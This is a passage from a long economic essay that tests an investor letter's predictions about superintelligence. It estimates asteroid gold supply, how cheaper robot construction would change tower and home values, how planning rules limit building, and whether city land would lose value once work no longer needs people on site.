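So bond investors don't seem to expect an explosion of growth. If Aschenbrenner's schedule is right, long-term bonds are very overpriced. This is probably his best-supported warning, because growth alone would cause the loss, whether or not any particular machine worked. But investors have had four years of rapid AI progress to change their minds, and yields fell after the releases that most impressed forecasters.

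### How much gold a flood would take

Gold has the same weakness as long-term bonds when real rates rise, because it pays no income. At a real rate of 10 percent, its price would have to rise by 77 percent after inflation over six years to match the return on bills. But the letter's argument is about supply, so the amounts matter.

The World Gold Council, an industry body, estimates that people have mined roughly 220,000 tonnes of gold. Nearly all of it still exists, as jewellery, bars and coins. Mines add about 3,700 tonnes a year, or 1.7 percent, so existing owners hold about sixty years' worth of production that they could sell.

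Because of this large stock, even a big increase in mining would lower the price only slowly. Suppose asteroids supplied another 3,700 tonnes a year, doubling yearly output. After ten years the world would have about 294,000 tonnes instead of 257,000, or 14 percent more. If people wanted to keep the same total value in gold, the price would be about 13 percent lower than without the asteroids. To halve the price this way, miners would have to bring back 220,000 tonnes, doubling the stock.

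Nobody has measured the gold in an asteroid directly at any scale, but meteorites give a reasonable idea. Iron meteorites, which come from the metal cores of broken-up bodies, contain very roughly one gram of gold per tonne. That is far more than ordinary rock on Earth, but it is about the same as the ore in many existing gold mines. At that concentration:

| Goal | Gold needed | Asteroid metal to process | Width of a solid metal asteroid that size |
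|---|---|---|---|
| Double yearly output | 3,700 tonnes a year | 3.7 billion tonnes a year | about 1 km, every year |
| Double the existing stock | 220,000 tonnes | 220 billion tonnes | about 4 km |

The yearly figure is about twice the world's steel production. At late-2026 prices of about $120 a gram, each tonne of asteroid metal would contain about $120 of gold. Sales of that gold and any other metals would have to cover the cost of reaching the asteroid, refining the metal and bringing the products back to Earth. Platinum is a much more likely target, because iron meteorites often contain around ten times as much platinum as gold and the world's mines produce only about 180 tonnes of it a year. Doubling platinum output would take roughly 18 million tonnes of asteroid metal, about a two-hundredth of what gold would require. If asteroid mining does crash the price of a precious metal in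 the 2030s, that metal will probably be platinum.

### Asteroid mining so far

Space agencies have brought back about 127 grams of asteroid material in total. Japan's first Hayabusa probe returned less than a milligram of dust in 2010, and Hayabusa2 returned 5.4 grams in 2020. NASA's OSIRIS-REx delivered 121.6 grams from the asteroid Bennu in 2023, seven years after launch. The mission cost nearly $1.2 billion, or close to $10 million a gram, which is about 80,000 times the price of gold. Bennu is rich in carbon, and judging by similar meteorites, the gold in the sample is worth a fraction of a cent.

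That isn't a fair estimate of the cost of mining, because the scientists wanted a clean sample, and collecting a thousand tonnes would cost far less per gram. The missions are better evidence of how long the trips take. NASA's Psyche spacecraft, which carries cameras and other instruments but no mining equipment, launched in October 2023 and is due to reach a metal-rich asteroid about 220 kilometres across in August 2029. The asteroid may contain tens of thousands of times as much gold as people have ever mined, but its density is only about half that of solid iron, and scientists don't yet know how much of it is metal.

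Private companies have made less progress, and none has yet brought back any asteroid material. Planetary Resources, backed by Google executives, ran short of money and sold itself to a blockchain company in 2018. AstroForge, a Californian start-up that hopes to mine platinum-group metals, launched a small probe called Odin in February 2025 to photograph an asteroid, but lost contact with it soon afterwards.

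Superintelligence could speed up the design of spacecraft and refineries, and better engines could shorten the journeys. But on the letter's dates, if superintelligence arrives in 2028, a mission would have only about four years to choose an asteroid, launch, travel, mine and return with gold in 2032. Under Aschenbrenner's assumptions, it seems possible that a demonstration mission could bring back a few kilograms by then. That would satisfy his condition that people are able to mine asteroids, but it wouldn't make gold plentiful.

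To go from a demonstration to flooding the gold market, the robots would need to build more robots in space. Suppose the first mission lands 1,000 tonnes of equipment, and equipment can process a hundred times its own weight each year. Doubling the world's gold output would then take 37 million tonnes of equipment, so the initial stock of machines would have to double about fifteen times. That would take until the mid-2040s if the machines doubled every year, or about four years if they doubled every three months. A price collapse in the early 2030s therefore requires machines to double close to every three months, starting almost immediately. Even then, the extra gold would have to accumulate for years before it rivalled the existing stock.

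Robots mining on Earth look like a quicker threat to the gold price. They could mine ore of the same quality, and lower costs would make poorer deposits worth digging. But the deposits that companies can profitably mine today hold only about 60,000 tonnes of gold. Adding all of that to the stock at once would lower the price by about a fifth, on the same assumption about buyers. The price would collapse only if miners opened up far larger amounts of poor ore.

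### How aluminium became cheap

Aluminium is a precedent for a precious metal becoming cheap. In the early 1850s, chemists could make it only in tiny quantities, and it cost more than gold. It still cost about as much as silver in 1884, when builders put an aluminium tip on the Washington Monument. Two years later, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found a way to extract the metal with electricity. The American price fell from nearly $5 a pound in 1888 to less than $1 in 1893, and aluminium soon became an ordinary industrial material.

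The case of aluminium supports Aschenbrenner's principle, since the metal was precious only because it was hard to make, and it lost its high price within a few years of a better method. But aluminium makes up about 8 percent of the Earth's crust, so producers had almost unlimited ore once chemists had solved the extraction problem. The existing stock was also so small that a few years of larger production far exceeded it. Gold makes up only a few billionths of the crust, and cheaper refining would not change the need to handle about a million tonnes of metal or ore for each tonne of gold.

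### Why the price should fall before the gold arrives

The gold price could still fall long before any spacecraft returned. Most people who invest in gold expect to sell it later, so what they will pay depends on the price they expect to get. If everyone knew that gold would lose 90 percent of its value in 2032, nobody would pay the full price in 2031. Buyers in 2030 would foresee that and pay less too, and so on back to today.

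In practice investors would be unsure. Let q be the probability they give to a flood that cuts the future price by 90 percent. The average price they expect is then

(1 − q) · P + q · 0.1P = P · (1 − 0.9q)

where P is the price they expect without a flood. If q rises from zero to 10 percent, the expected price falls by 9 percent, and today's price should fall by about the same proportion. At $3,700 an ounce that is a loss of about $330, with no new gold on the market. A belief can therefore do damage that the machines could not do for decades. The fall could be larger if gold's reputation for scarcity is the main reason people want it, because they might switch to something else as soon as they stopped trusting it.

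Aschenbrenner's letter was dated 24 November and, according to Faisal's *AI Is Now Building Itself* (2026), had been circulating among investors since Friday 27 November. Gold was already falling before he sent it. EconoTimes' *Spot Gold Returns Above $3,600 Despite 0.14% Intraday Decline* (2026) reports a 10.2 percent loss over the 30 days to 18 November. On 1 December gold stood at $3,595 an ounce, down 0.86 percent during the day. Kitco's *Gold and silver rally as weak services hiring offsets resilient U.S. growth* (2026) puts it at about $3,733 late on 3 December, 3.8 percent higher than two days earlier.

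Kitco attributes the rise to renewed investment demand, threats to shipping in the Middle East and mixed news about American jobs. There is no sign that traders rushed to sell because of asteroids. The test can't detect a small change of opinion, though. If the letter had convinced investors that a flood was one percentage point more likely, the price should have fallen by about 0.9 percent, or $33. Gold moved by more than that on both 2 and 3 December for other reasons.

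## Buildings when robots do the construction

Aschenbrenner's argument about buildings depends on robot crews making skyscrapers much cheaper to replace. According to 金融界, renovation would also become cheaper. But a buyer also pays for the land, and cheaper construction does not directly reduce its value.

Land makes up a much larger share of a home's value in some cities than in others. Around 2019 it accounted for 60.9 percent in the Los Angeles metropolitan area and 15.9 percent in Buffalo, according to the property broker Redfin. Statista's *Land price as a share of property value in selected cities* puts Los Angeles at 74 percent in 2021, and *AEI Land Price and Land Share Indicators (dataset)*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, puts San Francisco County at about 71 percent in 2020. The areas and methods differ, so comparing these figures doesn't show whether land's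 share rose over time. Using millions of appraisals from 2012 to 2019, Larson, Shui and colleagues (2019) found in *The Price of Residential Land for Counties, ZIP codes, and Census Tracts* that land prices rose faster than house prices in large metropolitan areas.

All these figures are for homes. A skyscraper spreads the cost of its site over dozens of floors, so the building can be more than half the price even on very expensive land.

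### A $500 million tower

Suppose a tower earns $25 million a year after running costs. Investors who accept a 5 percent yield will pay $500 million for it. If an equivalent building would cost $300 million to construct, the land must be worth the other $200 million. *Scaling behavior in land markets* describes this subtraction as the usual way to price land outside Japan, where valuers normally price the land and the building separately.

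If construction costs fell by 80 percent, developers could put up an equivalent building for $60 million, and the existing one would be worth at most that. With the land still at $200 million, the tower would be worth $260 million, 48 percent less than before. An owner with a $300 million mortgage would owe more than the property was worth. To offset the loss, the land would have to rise to $440 million, or 2.2 times its old value.

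The building is worth "at most" $60 million because an old tower is rarely as good as a new one. If this one needed $100 million of renovation to match a new building, the structure was worth only $200 million before costs fell. After an 80 percent fall in all construction costs, it would be worth $40 million. Its owner would lose $160 million instead of $240 million because the renovation would also be $80 million cheaper.

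The same calculation works for any property. If the building is a share s of the price and construction costs fall by a share k, the price falls by s · k when land doesn't change. To offset that, the land value has to be multiplied by

1 + k · s / (1 − s)

Applied to Redfin's land shares, with the same 80 percent fall in costs and ignoring the age of the houses, this gives:

| Metropolitan area | Land share | Fall in price if land is unchanged | Land value needed to offset it |
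|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 61% | 31% | 1.5 times today's |
| New York | 46% | 43% | 1.9 times |
| Indianapolis | 18% | 66% | 4.6 times |
| Buffalo | 16% | 67% | 5.2 times |

So if the prediction is right, ordinary houses in cheap cities are most at risk of losing value, much more than the Manhattan skyscraper Aschenbrenner used as his example.

Homes in the cheapest cities have some protection from falling construction costs, because replacement cost is only a ceiling on a building's value. *Paying for Dirt*, a comparison of home values with construction costs, finds that the average home in the Detroit area sells for less than it would cost to replace. If a house there costs $300,000 to build and sells for $200,000, construction costs can fall by a third before a new house competes with the old one. An 80 percent fall would still be far more than that.

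### When the saving goes to landowners

Holding the land value constant means assuming that rents fall. At a 5 percent yield, a tower worth $260 million earns $13 million a year in rent after running costs, so that income must have fallen by almost half. Cheap construction lowers rents only if developers build enough new space to compete for tenants.

Suppose the city allows no more towers than before. No extra towers compete for tenants, so the tower still earns $25 million and is still worth $500 million. But a developer can now build it for $60 million, and would pay up to $440 million for a site with permission to build. Rival developers will bid the land price up to about that. The price rises 2.2-fold, as before, because the landowner collects the entire saving on construction.

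In this case, an investor who owns both the tower and the land loses nothing, but one who owns only the tower and rents the land could lose heavily at the next ground rent review. *Why real estate is the only investment that matters*, an online forum post, starts from Aschenbrenner's premise that AI will make construction cheap but reaches the opposite conclusion, that prime property will become more valuable. The conclusions differ because they rest on different assumptions about how much anyone will be allowed to build.

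Most cities would fall somewhere between these cases. If tenants as a group go on spending the same amount on space, and the yield stays at 5 percent, the results are:

| Extra floor space in the city | Value of the tower | Building | Land |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $500 million | $60 million | $440 million |
| 20% | $417 million | $60 million | $357 million |
| 50% | $333 million | $60 million | $273 million |
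| 92% | $260 million | $60 million | $200 million |

The owner loses 48 percent only if the city nearly doubles its floor space. New York's housing stock grows by less than 1 percent in most years. At 1 percent a year, reaching the last row would take about 65 years. Robots could build much faster, but only where there was permission and space to build.

### What construction costs consist of

An 80 percent fall is only an illustration, and the press accounts of the letter give no figure. Whether a fall near that size is possible depends on what builders spend money on. *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2022) puts labour at 41.9 percent of the industry's revenue, capital such as machinery at 9.3 percent, and materials and bought-in services at 48.9 percent. *Where Has Construction Automation Been Successful?* (Potter, 2026)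 puts direct labour at close to half of the cost of a new American house, compared with 6 to 8 percent for a car.

Robots that did all of the site work for free would therefore cut the construction cost by somewhat less than half. For an 80 percent cut, all other costs would also have to fall by about two thirds. That is conceivable, because the bought-in services include subcontractors' labour, and people also work in the quarries, cement plants and steel mills that supply the materials. But the forecast then depends on lower costs throughout the supply chain, including energy, and not only on construction robots. If labour costs fell by 90 percent and all other costs by half, the total would fall by about 67 percent, and the $300 million building would cost about $100 million.

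Interest also adds to the cost of building. A developer who borrows $300 million at 8 percent for a three-year build, with half of the loan drawn on average, pays about $36 million in interest. Finishing in six months would cut that to $6 million. Waiting for a permit is a separate expense, because the developer has to own or reserve the site in the meantime. Two years' interest on a $200 million site is about $33 million at 8 percent, and $143 million at 31 percent, the interest rate that the textbook formula gives for explosive growth. In a fast-growing economy with slow permits, delay would be one of the largest costs of building.

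### Fifty years without progress

Construction has a poor record of adopting labour-saving technology, at least in the United States. Goolsbee and Syverson calculate that value added (output minus bought-in inputs) per worker was about 40 percent lower in 2020 than in 1970, after adjusting for prices. Manufacturing productivity rose more than ninefold between 1950 and 2020.

The size of the decline in construction productivity depends on a price index that may be wrong. When Goolsbee and Syverson adjust construction output with the general price index instead of the industry's own, productivity grows nearly as fast as in the rest of the economy. They therefore also counted houses, and found that American builders completed 2.63 single-family homes per employee in the early 1990s and 2.35 in the late 2010s. Because houses became larger, floor area per employee in single-family building still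 rose, but only by about 0.5 percent a year. It seems safer to say that productivity stagnated than that it collapsed.

In *Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?*, D'Amico, Glaeser and colleagues (2023) traced the number of homes built per construction worker back to 1900 and found that it rose steeply from about 1935 to 1970, often faster than cars per car worker. The largest builders of the 1960s put up thousands of similar homes on sites of more than 5,000 acres. Then output per worker fell sharply. NBER's *The Stagnation of US Construction Productivity* puts home-building productivity close to its 1930s level, while the car industry's output rose from 4.8 cars per employee a year in 1939 to around 25 by 2020.

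D'Amico and colleagues blame part of the decline on land-use rules, which spread in the same years. In their model, large projects are less likely to win approval than small ones, so builders propose small ones. Many small sites are harder to supervise than a few large ones, which keeps firms small, and small firms have little reason to invest in technology. Home builders with 500 or more employees produce four times as many homes per employee as those with fewer than 20. In the direct evidence on regulation, however, a difference in strictness about as large as that between Atlanta and San Francisco is associated with only a little over 5 percent less revenue per employee, so these rules probably explain some of the stagnation but not most of it.

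The model implies that a builder who puts up six houses a year will not develop a bricklaying machine. But the builder might well rent a general-purpose robot by the hour if someone else had developed it, and then the size of the firm would matter much less.

### Robots on building sites in 2026

To find which kinds of automation have worked, Potter had Claude search more than 5,600 issues of three trade journals from the mid-nineteenth century to the early 1980s, and added a wider web search. The earliest attempt he knows of is a plastering machine from 1853. Nearly all the successes involved either work that builders could move into a factory, such as fabricating steel or casting concrete panels, or site work simple enough for a machine to repeat one motion along a fixed path, such as paving a road.

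That record comes from machines that could not see or plan. Robots run by modern AI models may escape the pattern, and the letter's forecast about buildings depends on their doing so. So far firms are mostly at the trial stage:

- The large Japanese contractor Shimizu is testing AI-controlled humanoid robots on its sites because it can't find enough workers, according to Quirke (2026), in *Japan’s Shimizu tests humanoid AI robots on site*.
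- Ng (2026), in *Turning to robots amid S’pore’s construction labour crunch*, counts more than 25 types of robot on 60 projects in Singapore, among them a machine that installs concrete wall panels. High costs and unproven technology are holding builders back.
- McLaren Construction plans to use autonomous four-legged robots, as Stanton (2026), in *McLaren Construction deploys autonomous robots on its sites*, reports.
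- Gravis Robotics, a Swiss start-up that converts heavy equipment to run without a driver, raised $200 million with SoftBank's backing, according to Thibault (2026), in *Autonomous equipment tech firm Gravis Robotics raises $200M*.

The newest and most ambitious machine is Mantis, a four-legged robot meant to assemble buildings on site, which the London firm All3 showed on 2 December. Modern Robotics' *All3 unveils Mantis, a four-legged building-site robot* (2026) reports that a fleet will start work in Germany in 2027, with a block of small flats in Koblenz among its first projects, and cautions that the savings figures come from All3 itself.

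The headline of Athow and Hale (2026), *Construction sites are probably one of the hardest environments you could ask*, quotes a specialist who ranks building sites among the hardest places for an autonomous machine to work. The layout changes daily, and a robot may have to share the site with many trades. None of these projects shows a robot crew putting up a large building, or a large fall in the total cost of one. They do show that contractors are short of workers and willing to pay for alternatives, so contractors will be ready to buy if the robotics breakthrough that Aschenbrenner expects at the end of 2027 arrives.

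### Whether planning rules keep prices above cost

If finished property sells for much more than it costs to build, developers should build more until the gap closes. The economists Edward Glaeser, Joseph Gyourko and Raven Saks used this idea in 2005 to study Manhattan. In a city of tall buildings, a developer can supply another apartment without extra land by adding a floor. Manhattan apartments were selling for more than twice the cost of building them this way. Because home building is competitive, they concluded that land-use limits were stopping developers from adding floors.

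Gyourko and Jacob Krimmel later made a similar comparison for detached houses, using about 3,600 plots across 24 metropolitan areas. Developers pay much more for land with the right to build a house on it than homeowners pay for the same amount of land as extra garden. In the San Francisco area, the difference was roughly $400,000 for a quarter of an acre. Without limits on building, owners would split off their spare land and sell it until most of that difference disappeared.

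The interpretation has critics. Schuyler Louie, John Mondragon and Johannes Wieland (2025) found that when incomes rose between 2000 and 2020, prices, housing and population grew about as much in tightly regulated American cities as in permissive ones. On the usual view, higher incomes should mostly raise prices in regulated cities and mostly produce new homes in permissive ones. The Australian economist Cameron Murray argues separately that landowners with permission to build often hold back because selling many homes at once would lower the price of each.

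Louie and colleagues' finding seriously challenges the claim that regulation explains why prices rose faster in some cities than in others. It has less bearing on the existing gap between price and construction cost. If apartments sell for $1,000 a square foot and nobody adds a floor that would cost $400 a square foot to build, something other than construction cost is preventing it. Cutting that cost to $80 might not produce any more apartments. Murray's explanation has much the same implication, because landowners would keep the saving for as long as they released homes slowly.

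Aschenbrenner's prediction therefore works best in places like Atlanta, where developers have plenty of sites and competition keeps home values fairly close to construction costs. Buyers there would get most of the saving, and existing owners would take the loss. In Manhattan, robots would mainly enrich landowners. D'Amico and colleagues complicate his own example by finding that office construction costs in New York, Los Angeles and San Francisco remain extremely high by world standards, even after adjusting for American wages and material prices. They note that local building regulation is strictest in those same markets. If these rules raise costs, robots would remove only part of the expense.

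### Would superintelligence change the rules?

AI could speed up the planning process. A developer's application, traffic study and environmental report might take an afternoon instead of a year. But opponents would have the same tools. In 2025, a British service called Objector was already selling AI-written objections to planning applications. A council that receives ten thousand well-argued objections would still have to decide whose interests come first.

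Cheap construction would also give existing owners more reason to defend the limits. In the tower example, the scarcity of sites accounted for $200 million of the price before the robots arrived and $440 million afterwards, so owners who persuaded the city to keep its limits would be protecting more than twice as much wealth. Homeowners vote where they live, but many of the people who would move in if there were more homes vote elsewhere.

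On the same numbers, however, developers would have more to offer. Permission for one more tower would be worth up to $440 million, minus the site's value in its present use. A developer could share that gain with the neighbours, or a city could tax it and spend the money on schools and trains. Robots might also remove some complaints by finishing in weeks a job that now means three years of noise and lorries, though the tower would still cast a shadow and bring more people onto the pavement.

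Governments sometimes change building rules for reasons unrelated to AI. In 2016 Auckland allowed denser housing on about three quarters of its residential land, and the number of new homes it approved each year roughly doubled within five years. So limits on building are less fixed than the number of Leonardo paintings. An investor who relies on them is betting on decades of local politics, and one election could reduce the value of the investment more than robot construction would. But most large cities seem unlikely to rewrite their rules in the two to five years between superintelligence and its first great physical projects in the letter's timeline.

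### Historic buildings

Robots could reproduce a historic building's structure but not its history. Aschenbrenner applies his replacement-cost argument to magnificent buildings in general, and the press accounts mention no exception for historic ones. This is odd, because his case for the Mona Lisa rests on the value of historical artefacts.

People will accept a copy of a building for some purposes. German forces destroyed Warsaw's old town in the Second World War, and Poland rebuilt it from surviving fragments, photographs and eighteenth-century paintings. The rebuilt town has been on UNESCO's World Heritage list since 1980. Someone who wants high ceilings and carved stone might be just as happy with a new building that has them, and robot masons could build as many of those as people wanted.

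It is hard to separate what buyers pay for a building's history from what they pay for a good location. Gabriel Ahlfeldt, Nancy Holman and Nicolai Wendland studied English conservation areas, where the law protects the character of a whole neighbourhood. Homes there sold for about 23 percent more than homes elsewhere, but only about 9 percent more after the researchers adjusted for size, type and location. Even if that 9 percent premium were completely safe, it would be small compared with the losses in the table of cities above.

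Preservation law also usually stops the owner of a protected building from replacing it with something larger, so the owner gains less from cheap construction than a neighbour whose building is unprotected. Cheap restoration would help the owner much more. Suppose a run-down protected house would be worth $2 million in good condition, and the repairs cost $800,000. A buyer will pay about $1.2 million for it. If robots cut the cost of the repairs by 80 percent, the same buyer could pay $1.84 million, or 53 percent more. This gain depends on restored houses staying scarce and on the authorities accepting the robots' work. They may want traditional methods, as in the rebuilding of Notre-Dame's roof after the fire, when carpenters hewed the oak beams with axes although a sawmill would have been quicker.

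A building's fame does little for an investor who doesn't own the land under it. The Chrysler Building in New York, a protected landmark since 1978, stands on land owned by Cooper Union, a college. An Abu Dhabi state fund paid $800 million for 90 percent of the building in 2008. The yearly ground rent then rose from less than $8 million to $32.5 million, and in 2019 the building sold for about $150 million. Much of the income the fund had hoped to keep was now going to Cooper Union, though ageing offices and newer competitors also hurt the price.

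## City land when industry can move anywhere

Aschenbrenner's other prediction about real estate implies that land, as well as buildings, could lose value. If robots move industry to deserts, to the sea and perhaps eventually off the planet, a plot in a big city could become much less valuable even if nobody builds anything new nearby.

### The argument in five premises

金融界 gives his reason for expecting industry to leave. Employers pay a premium to be in big cities partly because they can find workers and infrastructure there, and robots would supply the labour anywhere. In this account cities lose only part of their economic standing, which is milder than the summary in 东方财富网, which has cities losing their value. To get from there to a fall in land prices, the argument needs five premises:

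1. City land is expensive mainly because of the work that people do there.
2. Robots and AI can do that work in places where few people live.
3. Companies will move once they can.
4. When the work leaves, people stop paying extra to live in the city.
5. Nothing else pushes the price of city land back up.

The press accounts cover roughly the first three, and the reader has to supply the others.

Much of the move that Aschenbrenner predicts has already happened. New York City had about a million manufacturing jobs around 1950 and now has fewer than 60,000, because lorries, shipping containers and cheap suburban land drew the factories away. In the 1970s the city lost about a tenth of its population and nearly went bankrupt. Yet land in midtown Manhattan is worth far more today than when garment workshops filled it, because offices replaced them. Nothing comparable replaced Detroit's car plants,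 and the city's population fell from 1.85 million in 1950 to about 640,000.

AI that does the work of banks and law firms is probably a bigger danger to Manhattan than robot factories in the desert, since that work replaced manufacturing in the city. The danger is also closer, because software can take over office work without robots.

### Why people pay to be near one another

Agglomeration is economists' term for the gain in productivity or pleasure from being near other people and firms. A lawyer in New York can specialise in shipping insurance because the city has enough clients. A worker who loses a job there has hundreds of other employers within the same commute, and people in the same trade pick up ideas from one another. Studies typically find that doubling a city's size raises output per worker by roughly 3 to 8 percent.

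Gabriel Ahlfeldt, Stephen Redding, Daniel Sturm and Nikolaus Wolf measured the value of being near jobs and other residents by comparing Berlin land prices block by block before the Second World War, during the city's division and after reunification. Berlin's main business district before the war was in what became East Berlin, so the division cut West Berlin off from it. Prices in the western blocks closest to the old centre fell relative to the rest of West Berlin, then recovered after the Wall came down. The researchers estimated that doubling the density of jobs around a block raises productivity there by about 5 percent, and that doubling the density of residents makes the area about 11 percent more attractive to live in. Both effects almost disappear beyond ten minutes' travel.

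Robots and AI weaken the first of those effects, because AI workers can exchange what they know over a network, but they weaken the second much less. If Berlin is typical, a good part of what people pay for in a city would remain after the jobs left.

### Rent and distance from the centre

A simple model, which William Alonso developed in the 1960s, shows how this affects land prices. Everyone in a city travels to the centre and lives on a plot of the same size. Someone who lives further out pays more for travel, so landlords there have to charge less. Rents adjust until every location costs the same overall, because otherwise people would move to the cheaper ones and bid up the rent. If R(d) is the yearly land rent at a distance of d kilometres, t is the yearly cost of travel per kilometre, and D is the distance to the edge of the city, then

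R(d) + t · d = R(D) + t · D

and therefore

R(d) = R(D) + t · (D − d)

Central land is expensive in this model only because it saves travel. At the edge, land competes with farming, which sets a minimum rent.

Suppose the city's edge is 20 kilometres from the centre and a plot there, with roads and pipes, rents for $1,000 a year. Each kilometre from the centre costs a household $500 a year in fares, fuel and time, of which $300 is for commuting and $200 is for other trips, such as seeing friends or going to the theatre. A plot at the centre then rents for $1,000 + $500 × 20, or $11,000 a year. The table shows how that changes.

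| Situation | Rent at the centre | Rent at 10 km | Rent at 20 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $11,000 | $6,000 | $1,000 |
| People work from home two days a week | $8,600 | $4,800 | $1,000 |
| All travel costs half as much | $6,000 | $3,500 | $1,000 |
| Travel costs half as much and each household takes twice the land | $4,500 | $3,300 | $2,000 |
| Nobody commutes, but other trips continue | $5,000 | $3,000 | $1,000 |
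| Nobody commutes, and people pay three times as much to avoid other travel | $13,000 | $7,000 | $1,000 |
| Nobody travels to the centre at all | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

When travel gets cheaper and people use the saving to live more spaciously, the city spreads to about 28 kilometres. The rent on a plot of the original size doubles at the old edge and falls by more than half at the centre. Cheap travel therefore moves land value outwards as well as reducing it.

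Aschenbrenner's prediction lies somewhere in the last three rows. If all work leaves the centre, its land loses 91 percent of its rent if people have no other reason to visit, and 55 percent if they still go there for company and entertainment. Richer people usually pay more to save time, and if they would pay 2.5 times as much to avoid each kilometre of those trips, the centre's rent returns to its old level even with no jobs there. Self-driving cars would push the rent down, because passengers who can sleep or watch a film mind the journey less.

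### What remote work did to offices and homes

The pandemic tested part of this. According to surveys by Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis, Americans worked from home on about 7 percent of paid workdays in 2019, around 60 percent in the spring of 2020, and a little over a quarter since 2023.

Arpit Gupta, Vrinda Mittal and Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh studied the effect on offices, using lease records from markets across the United States. Lease revenue fell by 17.5 percent after inflation between January 2020 and May 2022. This understates the loss, because office leases run for many years and most tenants had not yet had to decide whether to renew. The researchers therefore built a model that follows a building's leases as they expire and values the remaining income. The 2022 version of their paper estimates that New York offices lost 45 percent of their value in 2020 and would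 still be down 39 percent in the long run. It puts the long-run loss for the whole country at $453 billion. The newest and best buildings lost less, because companies that cut their space often moved to better buildings.

With Jonas Peeters, the same researchers studied homes in the 30 largest American metropolitan areas. During 2020, rents 50 kilometres from the centre rose about 12 percentage points more than rents at the centre, and house prices there rose about 5 points more than prices at the centre. A house price reflects many years of future rent, so the smaller change in prices suggests that buyers expected much of the shift to reverse.

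Arjun Ramani and Bloom used postal change-of-address records to study this movement, which they named the donut effect. People who left the centres of the largest cities moved mainly to the suburbs of the same cities, and few went to distant small towns. That makes sense if they still had to be in the office three days a week. In later work with Joel Alcedo, they found that the central counties of the largest metropolitan areas had lost about 8 percent of their pre-pandemic population to other parts of the country.

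But remote work raised the total demand for housing, so some of the value that office owners lost moved into house prices. American house prices rose by 23.8 percent between late 2019 and late 2021, and John Mondragon and Johannes Wieland attribute more than half of the increase to people who worked at home and wanted more room.

City housing has recovered from the pandemic much better than offices have. About a fifth of American office space was empty going into 2026, close to a record, although Manhattan had just had its busiest year for office leasing since before the pandemic. Apartment rents in San Francisco fell by about a quarter in 2020, but in 2025 they were rising faster than in almost any other large American city, partly because AI companies were hiring there. OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco, one of the world's most expensive cities, even though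 their products can be used anywhere with a network connection.

Remote work is a mild test, because the workers kept their jobs and most still went to the office for part of the week. It supports the rent model's prediction that central land loses value when fewer people need to travel to it, but gives less support to the idea that people leave big cities altogether when they can work elsewhere.

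Evidence from earlier automation also fits the letter poorly. *The Urban-Rural Divide in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) estimates that exposure to automation reduces employment about 60 percent more in rural regions than in cities, where displaced workers find new tasks faster. This protection would last only as long as there were new tasks to move into, and Aschenbrenner forecasts that those will eventually run out.

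### Living in a city without a job there

Land is already very expensive in some places with few important employers. Houses in Aspen, a small ski town in Colorado, often sell for more than $10 million, and most buyers made their money elsewhere. Retired people who could live anywhere often stay in London or Paris.

Landymore summarises the claim as saying that robots will be able to build anything anywhere. Such robots could build an opera house in the desert, but they couldn't supply its audience or the few thousand other people a Manhattan resident might want to meet.

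A new city also has a coordination problem, because hardly anyone wants to be among the first to live there, even if millions would be happy to live there together. Saudi Arabia planned for 1.5 million people to live in The Line, a mirrored city in its north-western desert, by 2030, but by 2024 it had reportedly cut that target to fewer than 300,000. Brazil succeeded with Brasília, which opened in 1960 on a nearly empty plateau and now has close to three million inhabitants. But Brazil could move the national government there and make civil servants follow their jobs, whereas a government in a fully automated economy would have few jobs to move.

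AI might even make proximity more important. In *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, Imas describes a "relational sector" of goods and services that people value partly because a human took part in making or delivering them. Many of these, such as restaurant meals and doctor's visits, involve meeting face to face. If most remaining paid work is like this, workers will still want to live near their customers. Imas stresses that economists don't yet have data on how much extra people would pay for human involvement.

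### Land as the scarce factor after automation

Several economists who have modelled full automation expect land to do well, for the same reason Aschenbrenner likes the Mona Lisa. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, divides economic history by what limits production. Before the Industrial Revolution, output depended on land and labour, and land was scarce because the population could grow. In the industrial age, output has depended on capital and labour, and labour has been scarce because people can build machines faster than they can raise workers. Once machines can replace workers, the bottleneck becomes whatever nobody can reproduce. Korinek thinks land is likely to rise in value as the economy grows, and that housing may become more expensive relative to computers and robots. He also gives the Mona Lisa as an example of something in limited supply, so he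 groups together two assets that the letter puts at opposite ends of its ranking.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), which Korinek wrote with Donghyun Suh, lists land, space, minerals and sunlight as possible fixed factors, and treats chips and chip factories as bottlenecks that producers can eventually remove. When the model includes a fixed factor, the economy settles into a steady state instead of growing without limit. According to *Korinek & Stiglitz — AI, Innovator Rents and Non-Distortionary Redistribution*, a summary by a group that campaigns for land taxes, Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz describe a case in which wages fall and "the owners of non-reproducible factors absorb all the rents".

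Landowners might not keep those rents, because governments could tax them. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that taxing a factor in fixed supply doesn't reduce the supply, which makes land an unusually good thing to tax. A city plot also can't move to another country, and its owner can't hide it. If most voters had lost their wages while landlords grew rich, such a tax would probably be popular.

It is also uncertain whether the rents would rise at all. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, works out a condition for this, using a model with an automated good, a good in fixed supply such as land, and a stock of other resources. Total land rent is

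(β/γ) · (M − qX)

where M is the stock of other resources and qX is the part of it that goes into making automated goods. The ratio β/γ measures how much people want land compared with using the remaining resources directly. Land rent rises with automation only if the spending on automated goods, qX, falls. A lower price per unit, q, isn't enough, because people may respond by buying much more.

For example, let M be 100 and β/γ be 0.5. If people spend 60 on automated goods, land earns 0.5 × 40, or 20. If those goods become so cheap that people can buy all they want for 30, land earns 35. If people discover so many new automated goods that they spend 80, land earns 10. Land's earnings therefore depend on how quickly people tire of more automated goods. The model leaves out construction and migration, both of which matter a lot for cities.

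Trammell expects people to keep finding new things to buy. He imagines an economist in medieval Mongolia who foresees automation and concludes that people will soon have enough yogurt, yurts and horses and will spend the rest of their money on singers. People instead went on to buy thousands of things the economist could not have imagined, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. Trammell was talking about wages, but new products could reduce land's share of spending in the same way. However, Americans have spent a fairly steady share of their budgets on housing since the 1960s, despite all the new products.

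If land keeps its share of spending, it has an important advantage over the bonds that the letter also condemns. The price of land that earns a rent R, growing at a rate g, is about

R / (r − g)

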